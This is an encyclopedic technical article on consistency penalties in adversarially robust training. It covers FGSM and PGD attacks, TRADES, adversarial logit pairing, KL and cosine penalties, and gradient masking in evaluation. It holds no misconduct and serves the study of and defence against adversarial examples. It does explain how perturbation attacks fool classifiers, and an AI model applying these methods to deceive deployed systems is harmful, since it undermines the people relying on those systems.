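# Layer-wise activation consistency penalties in adversarially robust training

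## Adversarial training and penalties on hidden layers

A layer-wise activation consistency penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows with the difference between the network's internal responses to an input and to a slightly altered copy of it. Researchers add it to make networks resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a mistake. Most of the work concerns image classifiers. The idea has since spread to intrusion detection and to language models, where the altered copy is a prompt with misleading text around it.

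### Layers, losses and gradients

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to the results. Layers between the input and the output layer are called hidden layers. For input x, hidden layer l outputs a vector of numbers called its activation, h_l(x). The number of units in the layer is its width, d_l. The last layer produces ten scores, called logits, which a fixed formula converts into ten probabilities.

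The multipliers in these sums are the network's parameters, θ. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of examples and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

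### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for very small input changes that would alter a network's classification, and found one for every sample they tried in every network they studied. Random noise is far less damaging. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at about half.

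In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a mostly arithmetic explanation of adversarial examples. Suppose a first-layer unit sums 3,072 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of magnitude 0.01, and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Changing one input by that much shifts the sum by about 0.0003. If the attacker matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight, the shifts add up and the sum moves by almost 1. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.02.

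Adversarial training means training on perturbed inputs chosen to make the current model fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here y is the correct label, L the loss, δ the attacker's change and ε the limit on the size of that change, commonly 8/255 per colour value for CIFAR-10. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples it produces. If training brought the true inner maximum close to zero, no permitted change could fool the network on those examples. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack, and permitted changes that the attack misses may still fool the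 network.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is a one-step attack. It computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every input value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss: x' = x + ε · sign(g). Training on such inputs cut one digit classifier's error rate under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually starting from a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves each value a short distance in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. When they trained on FGSM inputs with a large budget instead, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that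 FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

### The general penalty

Adversarial training compares the network's answer on x' with the correct label. A consistency penalty compares the network with itself, on the clean input x and the perturbed input x':

total loss = task loss + λ Σ_l w_l D(h_l(x), h_l(x'))

The task loss is the ordinary classification loss on x, x' or both. D is a distance between two activations, w_l is the weight on layer l, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on labels, so it can also use unlabelled data. *Robust Alignment* (2026) traces this kind of regularisation to semi-supervised learning, where most examples have no label.

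The formula leaves five choices open: how to make x', which layers to include, which distance to use, whether to hold the clean activations fixed, and how to weight the layers.

Making x' with random noise takes the least computation, and PGD is a much harsher method. An attack can also target the penalty itself by searching for the x' whose activations are furthest from the clean ones. The penalty can apply to a single late layer, a block of layers or the whole network. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) average it over several layers in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* and report that late layers work best.

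The choice of distance determines what counts as a change. Squared distance depends on how large the activations are, relative error divides by the length of the clean activation, and cosine distance compares only directions. KL divergence requires probability distributions, so it suits the output layer most naturally. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the perturbed activation towards the clean one or by moving the clean one towards the perturbed one. Waseda and colleagues prevent the second by treating the clean activation as a constant, an operation known as stop-gradient. Layer weights are needed even when a designer wants to treat all layers alike, because if every unit changes by 0.1, the summed squared change is 10 in a layer of 1,000 units and 0.1 in a layer of ten.

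Penalties of this kind are about as old as adversarial training. Gu and Rigazio proposed a layer-wise one in 2014. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) introduced stability training, which compared only final embeddings or output probabilities. It made x' with random noise and was meant for incidental distortions such as image compression and cropping. Its task loss used only clean inputs, because training the main task on noisy copies had lowered an image-ranking network's score from 7,312 to 5,065 at the strongest noise level. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) later found that, for specific transformations, the method matched or outperformed adding distorted images to the training set. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient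 Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2018) instead perturbed the hidden activations directly, with no penalty on their difference. TRADES, a 2019 method that *SORA* (2026) restates, combined an iterated attack with a KL penalty on the outputs.

### Why penalise hidden layers

The attacker's budget limits only the change to the input. If layer l can amplify a change by a factor of at most K_l, the network can amplify it by at most the product of these factors, and *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that this bound can grow exponentially with depth. Eight layers that each double a change would multiply it by 256. Most changes stay well below the bound, but an attack searches for ones that come close to it.

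An experiment with image denoisers shows small input errors growing through the layers of a real network. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) placed a second network in front of a fixed classifier to clean up attacked photographs. They first trained it to match the pixels of the original image. At an attack budget of 16/255, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, yet the classifier's accuracy was 13.8%, against 14.4% with no denoiser. The relative error left after denoising grew from layer to layer, and near the output it was almost as large as the error from the attack without denoising. Random noise did not grow in this way. When they trained the denoiser to match the classifier's logits instead, accuracy on the same test rose to 69.2%, although the pixel error was larger than in the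 attacked images.

This is good evidence that closeness at the input is the wrong target. It is weaker evidence for penalising every layer, since the successful denoiser matched only the logits. The argument for penalising hidden layers is that the penalty acts where the perturbation starts to grow, whereas an output penalty measures only the end result. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, explicitly require the difference between activations at each layer to be at most a constant times the difference between the inputs. This is stricter than a correct answer needs. A network might carry a perturbation through its first four layers and discard it in the fifth, and a penalty on layer two would still apply. Waseda and colleagues' finding that late layers work best is consistent with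 this objection.

### Why a low penalty does not prove robustness

If a layer outputs the same vector for every image, its penalty is zero because h_l(x) = h_l(x') whatever the attacker does. The network is then useless, since everything after that layer receives no information about the image. Only the task loss discourages this solution, and a large enough penalty coefficient λ can outweigh it. For example, a ten-class network that assigns probability 0.1 to every class has a cross-entropy of 2.30 and zero penalty. A useful network with a task loss of 0.5 and a weighted penalty sum of 0.1 has a total loss of 0.5 + 0.1λ, so the constant network has the lower total loss once λ exceeds 18.

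Something close to this happens in practice even without a penalty. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks always predicted one fixed class after PGD training, although the same networks could learn accurate classifiers from clean images.

A squared-distance penalty can be reduced without making the network more robust. In a ReLU network, dividing one layer's weights and biases by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 leaves every output unchanged, including the wrong answers under attack, but reduces the earlier layer's penalty by a factor of 10,000.

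The penalty is also limited because training evaluates it only at the perturbed inputs its own attack finds. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues did well against attacks computed on the classifier alone, but Athalye and Carlini reduced accuracy to 0% by running PGD on the denoiser and classifier together in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018).

Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The figure depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each of the last three figures is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack with the same perturbation budget, so a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

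The most deceptive source of inflated robustness figures is gradient masking, where a model appears robust because gradient-based attacks get no useful signal. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a simple cause. When a network gives its chosen class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published defence, this happened at almost every pixel. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, restored the gradient.

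Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list symptoms of gradient masking: a one-step attack outperforms an iterative one, random search succeeds where gradients fail, or an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget does not reduce accuracy to zero. Checking for these symptoms is more important for consistency penalties than for most defences, because the penalties train a network to be flat around the training inputs, where attacks start, but it can still be steep a little further out. Liao and colleagues classed Gu and Rigazio's layer-wise penalty as a gradient-masking method, and *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES also shows masking at some settings.

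AutoAttack, a robustness test by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one of them with a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a careful evaluation also includes attacks designed for the particular defence.

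AutoAttack remains the accepted protocol. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, reports it alongside clean accuracy and several older attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On average, the 98 robust models in that category are 12.0 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. According to *Robust Alignment*, consistency regularisation usually lowers clean accuracy further.

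## KL penalties on outputs and on hidden layers

KL divergence fits a classifier's output layer without any adaptation, because the network already produces probabilities there. For two distributions p and q over the same classes, the definition is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_j p_j · ln(p_j / q_j)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose a three-class network outputs p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on a clean image and q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) on a perturbed copy. The first class contributes 0.7 × ln(1.75) ≈ 0.392 and the other two together contribute 0.3 × ln(0.5) ≈ −0.208, so KL(p‖q) ≈ 0.184. Reversing the arguments gives KL(q‖p) ≈ 0.192.

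The two directions nearly agree here, but *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that they can differ greatly near zero probabilities. If a stronger attack changes the output to q = (0.001, 0.899, 0.1), KL(p‖q) is 4.29 and KL(q‖p) is 1.34. KL(p‖q) grows without limit as q approaches zero on a class to which p assigns substantial probability. With this p, KL(q‖p) cannot exceed ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30.

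### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method called TRADES on this kind of penalty. They began by splitting robust error, the share of inputs that some permitted perturbation can turn into mistakes:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after some perturbation the attacker is allowed to make.

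A toy problem shows how reducing natural error can conflict with reducing robust error. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes from one interval of length ε to the next. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but an attacker who can move any input by ε can always reach a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

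The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error:

loss = CE(p(x), y) + β · max over x' of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x'))

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, p(x) is the vector of output probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). Boundary error counts yes-or-no outcomes and has no useful gradient, so the loss replaces it with a smooth quantity. Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error for two classes. They describe the extension to many classes as a heuristic.

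The formula above puts the clean output first, as is usual, but Zhang and colleagues say the two outputs can be swapped. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed output first. Anyone comparing published TRADES results therefore has to check which direction the code computes.

The attack maximises the same KL term that training then minimises. It can't start at x, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so has zero gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 before running PGD on the divergence. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they used ten steps of 0.007 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Training then holds x' fixed and updates the parameters once, with the gradient passing through both p(x) and p(x').

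The TRADES attack does not use the label. It searches for an input that changes the network's output as much as possible, whereas the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues searches for one that the network misclassifies. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, the KL term keeps the perturbed output close to that wrong answer, and only the cross-entropy term pushes towards the correct one.

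The coefficient β trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the exchange on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, under a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25. In the toy problem, as β grows without limit, the solution approaches the always-positive classifier,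 the constant network described earlier.

With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 84.92% on clean images, compared with 47.04% and 87.30% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also tested stability training, a 2016 method that generates x' with random noise, and it reached 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy. TRADES and stability training both penalise a difference between clean and perturbed outputs, so most of the gap between them probably comes from how they generate x'.

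### Adversarial logit pairing

Ten months before TRADES appeared, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had proposed a penalty on the logits. Writing z(x) for the logits on input x, their loss is

loss = CE on x and on x' + λ · ‖z(x) − z(x')‖²

Ordinary adversarial training gives x and x' the same label, but its loss does not encode that x' is more similar to x than to any other picture of the same class. Kannan and colleagues added the penalty to supply that information. Unlike TRADES, their method generates x' by attacking the classification loss, not by maximizing the difference in logits.

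Kannan and colleagues tested mainly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks were targeted, meaning that each aimed for a particular wrong class, and had a budget of 16/255. Under the strongest attack they tried, accuracy was 27.9% with logit pairing, 3.9% with adversarial training alone, and 1.5% with the best earlier defence in their comparison. No attack took more than ten steps.

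In hindsight, other results in the same paper look like reasons to doubt the sevenfold improvement on ImageNet. Pairing raised accuracy under attack much less on the two smaller datasets, from 93.2% to 96.4% on the digits of MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on photographs of house numbers. Kannan and colleagues also tried pairing random clean images, usually of different classes, and were surprised that this produced high apparent robustness on both smaller datasets. A penalty on unrelated images gives the network no information about which changes to ignore, but it does encourage smaller logits, and on MNIST penalising logit size directly worked even better.

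Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Using the released evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps with the same budget of 16/255. Targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

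The figures of 27.9% and 0.6% describe different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the re-evaluation result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figure came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the robustness of the released model, but outsiders have no model on which to check the original figure.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the classification loss around individual test images. Near some images, the paired network had a lower and bumpier loss surface than an ordinary network. PGD needed more steps against the paired network but still succeeded, and both networks had roughly 0% accuracy at the full budget. Engstrom and colleagues criticised the training attack for being targeted, because it lowered the loss for another class, whereas the min-max problem requires maximising the loss for the correct one.

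This form of gradient masking differs from the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein described. The paired network had gradients, but following them for ten steps did not produce an effective attack. A short attack on such a loss surface measures how quickly PGD converges and is weak evidence about whether an adversarial example exists. The remedy is to increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. The larger TRADES network's accuracy barely falls on this test, from 56.61% after 20 steps to 56.43% after 1,000, although this does not rule out every kind of masking.

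TRADES and logit pairing differ in the target of the training attack, the use of perturbed images in the task loss, and the datasets on which they were tested, as well as in the penalty. Their history therefore does not show that KL penalties are sound and squared ones are not. The weak training attack alone could explain why logit pairing failed, because a network can match its logits at the few points the attack finds and remain vulnerable elsewhere.

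### Turning activations into distributions

A KL penalty on a hidden layer first needs two probability distributions. Hidden activations don't qualify as they stand, since they can be negative or larger than 1 and do not sum to 1. (Attention weights in a transformer are an exception, and Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL, is a common choice for them.)

One option is to apply a softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities at the output:

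P_i = exp(h_i / T) / Σ_k exp(h_k / T)

Here h_i is the activation of unit i, and T is a temperature. Raising T makes the shares P_i more equal, and lowering it concentrates them on the largest activation. The same formula applied to the perturbed activation h' gives a second distribution Q, and the penalty is KL(P‖Q).

For image classifiers, the designer also has to decide what the softmax runs over. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in the image, and each filter's grid of outputs is called a channel. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 units, so a softmax over all of them gives each an average share of about 0.000015. Averaging each channel over its positions first leaves 64 numbers but discards the location of any change. Applying a softmax across the 64 channels at each position keeps the location and produces 1,024 divergences, which the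 penalty can average.

A softmax makes sense at the output because each image belongs to one class, so more probability for "cat" must mean less for the rest. Hidden units are not mutually exclusive in this way, so a unit that responds to fur and another that responds to whiskers can both be strongly active at once. Under a softmax, a rise in the fur unit's activation reduces the whisker unit's share even if the whisker unit's activation has not changed.

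The softmax also determines which changes in the activations affect the penalty. For h = (2, 1, 0) and T = 1, P ≈ (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Adding 5 to every unit gives (7, 6, 5). The factor exp(5) cancels in the softmax, so Q = P and the KL penalty is exactly zero. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, is 0.147 for the same change. Doubling every unit of h instead gives (4, 2, 0), for which the softmax KL is 0.160 and the cosine distance is zero.

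Adding the same constant to every activation does not change a softmax KL. This is harmless at the output, where the network's own softmax removes the constant, but in a hidden layer the shift can change what the next layer computes. If a unit in the next layer has incoming weights that sum to 3, adding 5 to every activation raises its weighted sum by 15. A softmax KL of zero at a hidden layer therefore does not guarantee that the rest of the network receives equivalent activations.

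The softmax also doesn't prevent training from lowering the penalty by shrinking the activations. Once the activations are small compared with T, softmax KL falls roughly with the square of their scale, as squared distance does. Rescaling adjacent layers as described earlier would therefore still reduce the penalty without making the network more robust.

At high temperatures, softmax KL becomes a form of squared distance. If n is the number of units and c_i = h'_i − h_i is the change in unit i, then

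KL(P‖Q) ≈ (1 / 2T²) · (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − mean of c)²

For the change from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) at T = 10, both sides of this formula are about 0.0033. The formula subtracts the mean because adding the same constant to every activation does not change the KL divergence. It divides by n so that a wide layer does not receive a larger penalty merely because it has more units. *Knowledge Distillation in Vision Transformers* (2023) gives the same reduction for output logits, assuming they have zero mean, so there is no shift to subtract.

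At low temperatures, the penalty depends mainly on which unit is largest. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, studied how temperature affects KL at the output in knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". They showed that KL focuses on matching logits as the temperature rises and on matching labels as it approaches zero. Matching logits generally gave better students, and a plain squared error between logits outperformed KL. This is some reason to prefer a high temperature, or squared distance, in a hidden layer too. The evidence is indirect because distillation compares two networks on the same image, with no attacker.

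The other option is to treat each activation as the centre of a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. *IBCircuit* (2026), which develops a way of finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, gives the divergence between two one-dimensional Gaussians:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ · [ ln(σ_P² / σ_Q²) + (σ_Q² + (μ_Q − μ_P)²) / σ_P² − 1 ]

Here μ is the centre of each Gaussian and σ its standard deviation. If the two standard deviations are equal, the logarithm is zero and the ratio of variances cancels the −1. Only the squared difference between the centres remains. Summing over independent units gives

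KL = ‖h − h'‖² / (2σ²)

This penalty is squared distance with a scale factor, and is the same in both directions. For the change from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0), it equals 2.5 when σ = 1 and 0.625 when σ = 2. Using one σ per layer is equivalent to giving that layer a weight of 1/(2σ²), while a separate σ for each unit makes the penalty stricter where activations normally vary little. If σ is trainable, training can lower the penalty by raising σ, so a designer would normally fix σ or estimate it from clean data.

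The Gaussian interpretation is justified when the network adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at that layer. Later layers then cannot increase the divergence, so the probability of any final answer differs between x and x' by at most √(KL/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 limits the difference to 0.1. Most networks add no such noise, so their σ is only a scale the designer chose.

### Gradients and saturation

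During training, the gradient of the penalty matters more than its value. For softmax KL with the clean distribution P first, the derivatives with respect to the perturbed and clean activations are

∂KL/∂h'_j = (Q_j − P_j) / T

∂KL/∂h_j = (P_j / T) · [ ln(P_j / Q_j) − KL(P‖Q) ]

The same formulas hold at the output, with T = 1 and logits in place of activations. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) with respect to the perturbed logits and about (0.263, −0.175, −0.088) with respect to the clean ones. Gradient descent therefore raises the first perturbed logit and lowers the first clean one, and the two outputs approach each other at similar rates.

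The balance disappears when both distributions are confident and disagree. Suppose the clean distribution is P = (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005) and the perturbed one is Q = (0.0005, 0.999, 0.0005). The largest gradient on the perturbed side is 0.9985, almost the maximum possible at T = 1. On the clean side it is only 0.011, because ln(P_1/Q_1) nearly equals the divergence and the two cancel. With the clean distribution first, KL therefore behaves almost as if there were a stop-gradient on a confident clean output, and nearly all the correction falls on the perturbed one. If the KL direction were reversed, training would mostly move the clean output towards the perturbed one. This is a stronger reason to care about direction than the small difference between 0.184 and 0.192.

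A gradient saturates when it stays near zero although the activations still differ. Softmax KL saturates when P and Q both put nearly all their weight on the same unit. With T = 1, let h = (20, 0, 0) and h' = (20, 8, 0). The second unit has moved by 8, but its share under Q and the gradient on it are both only about 0.000006. Squared distance would give that unit a gradient of 16. In a hidden layer with one dominant unit, an attack could change many smaller units substantially before a softmax KL penalty produced any noticeable correction.

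Raising the temperature spreads the shares more evenly but also weakens the gradient. *Adaptive Regularization of Labels* (2019) derives the factor 1/T in the first formula above. At high temperatures, the difference Q_j − P_j also shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T². Distillation methods therefore multiply the KL term by T², as *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains. The same correction would keep the strength of a hidden-layer penalty steady across high temperatures, but it is inaccurate at low temperatures, where Q_j − P_j does not scale this way.

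### KL as a squared error and a cross-entropy

The two gradient formulas look unrelated, but each is the gradient of a familiar loss. Cui, Tian and colleagues, in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023), found that KL between two softmax outputs trains a network exactly as this sum does:

¼ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k · [ (z_j − z_k) − (z'_j − z'_k) ]² − Σ_j p_j ln q_j

Here z and z' are the clean and perturbed logits. The first part is a weighted squared error. For every pair of classes, it compares the gap between their logits on the clean image with the gap on the perturbed one, weighted by the product of their clean probabilities. The second part is a cross-entropy that uses the clean output p as a soft label, a target that spreads its probability over several classes.

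The equivalence holds only if training treats the weights p_j p_k and the perturbed logits as constants in the squared error, and the soft label p as a constant in the cross-entropy. The squared error then updates only the clean logits, and the cross-entropy updates only the perturbed ones. The sum of the two terms has exactly the same gradients as KL but a different value. In the example with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the sum is 1.150 and KL is 0.184.

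A stop-gradient on the clean output therefore removes the squared error and leaves only the cross-entropy. Distillation routinely uses a stop-gradient in this way because the teacher is fixed. The weights in the squared error also depend on a single prediction, which may be wrong. If the network assigns low probability to both classes in a pair on the clean image, that pair has almost no weight, even if the image belongs to one of them.

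In a successor paper, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, changed both features. They let the squared error move the perturbed logits as well, and they raised the weights to the power 0.4, which makes them more equal: a ratio of 7 to 1 becomes about 2.2 to 1. They then replaced each image's own weights with weights based on its class as a whole. The June 2026 version of the paper reports the effect of each step on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes:

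| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decomposed form, equivalent to KL | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error also moves the perturbed logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Weights raised to the power 0.4 | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Class-level weights | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The top two rows use mathematically equivalent losses, so the differences between them, 0.33 points on clean images and 0.09 under attack, roughly indicate how much results vary between training runs. By comparison, letting the squared error move the perturbed logits raised robust accuracy by only 0.22 points. This is unsurprising, because both parts of the loss were already active in adversarial training. In distillation, where the fixed teacher had removed the squared error, the same change raised a student's ImageNet accuracy from 71.03% to 71.60%. Most of the gain in robustness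 came from the flatter weights, which added 1.28 points.

Overall, the changes improved clean accuracy by 2.89 points and robust accuracy by 1.62 points, whereas raising β in TRADES improves robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues also say their best models set a new state of the art on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Cui's code repository dates that result to 20 May 2023, so it doesn't show where the models rank now.

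The decomposition holds for any softmax, including one over hidden units. For hidden units, the squared-error term weights each pair by the product of their softmax probabilities, so the few largest activations dominate it. Flatter weights would spread the penalty over more of the layer. Raising the temperature has a similar effect, and all pairs approach equal weight as the temperature goes to infinity.

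## What cosine distance measures in a wide layer

Softmax KL has to turn a hidden layer into probabilities before it can compare anything. Cosine distance works on the activation vectors as they are, comparing their directions and ignoring their lengths:

cosine distance = 1 − cos φ = 1 − (h · h') / (‖h‖ ‖h'‖)

Here h and h' are one layer's clean and perturbed activations, h · h' is the sum of the products of their matching entries, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and φ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For h = (3, 4) and h' = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 0.96 and the distance is 0.04.

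### Scale and width

Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so one badly perturbed image cannot dominate a batch's penalty, as it can with KL divergence or squared distance. Multiplying either vector by a positive constant leaves the distance unchanged, so training cannot lower a cosine penalty by rescaling adjacent layers, as it can with squared distance.

Cosine distance doesn't grow with width. Suppose every unit has a clean activation of 1, and an attack raises half the units by 0.1 and lowers the other half by 0.1. The distance is 1 − 1/√1.01 ≈ 0.005 whether the layer has 10 units or 1,000, because the dot product and the squared lengths all grow in proportion to the number of units.

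The same cosine can still be much stronger evidence of agreement in a wide layer than in a narrow one. Two random vectors with independent Gaussian entries centred on zero have an average cosine of zero, because each vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scale the second to length 1, the cosine is the first entry of a random unit vector. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses the fact that the squares of the vector's d entries sum to 1 and have equal averages, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.25 at width 16 and 0.03 at width 1,024.

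At width 16, about 2% of random pairs of vectors have a cosine above 0.5. At width 1,024, a cosine of 0.5 is 16 standard deviations from zero, and the probability of exceeding it is below 10⁻⁶⁰. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution, which places over 99.7% of random pairs within 0.108 of zero at width 768. The vectors' entries need not be Gaussian, but *Axis Tour* (2024) states that no single coordinate may dominate the dot product.

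Clean and perturbed activations are not independent, and their cosine normally starts near 1. Width still affects how much the cosine varies for a change of a given size. If a perturbation adds a random vector half as long as h, the cosine is typically between 0.88 and 0.92 at width 16, and between 0.892 and 0.897 at width 1,024. In the wide layer, almost all of a random change is at right angles to h, so the cosine distance is nearly a fixed function of the relative error. This relationship may not hold under attack, because an attacker's change is not random.

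### The baseline in a ReLU layer

ReLU outputs are never negative, so the angle between two of them is at most 90 degrees and their cosine distance is at most 1. They are also not centred on zero, which raises the cosine of unrelated vectors. If g is a standard Gaussian variable, max(g, 0) has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and mean square 0.5. In a wide layer, two independent vectors of such values therefore have a cosine near 0.399²/0.5 = 1/π ≈ 0.32. The standard deviation at width d is about 0.74/√d, or roughly 0.18 at width 16 and 0.02 at width 1,024.

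The baseline rises with depth. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, give the rule for a very wide ReLU network with random weights, where θ is the angle between two inputs' activations at one layer:

cos θ_next = [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ] / π

Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and about 0.87 after ten. Two unrelated images would therefore have a cosine of about 0.87 in the tenth layer. Jakub and Nica found that the angle shrinks even faster in layers of finite width, and the narrower the layers, the faster it shrinks. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) reports that the cosine also varies more when layers have fewer units.

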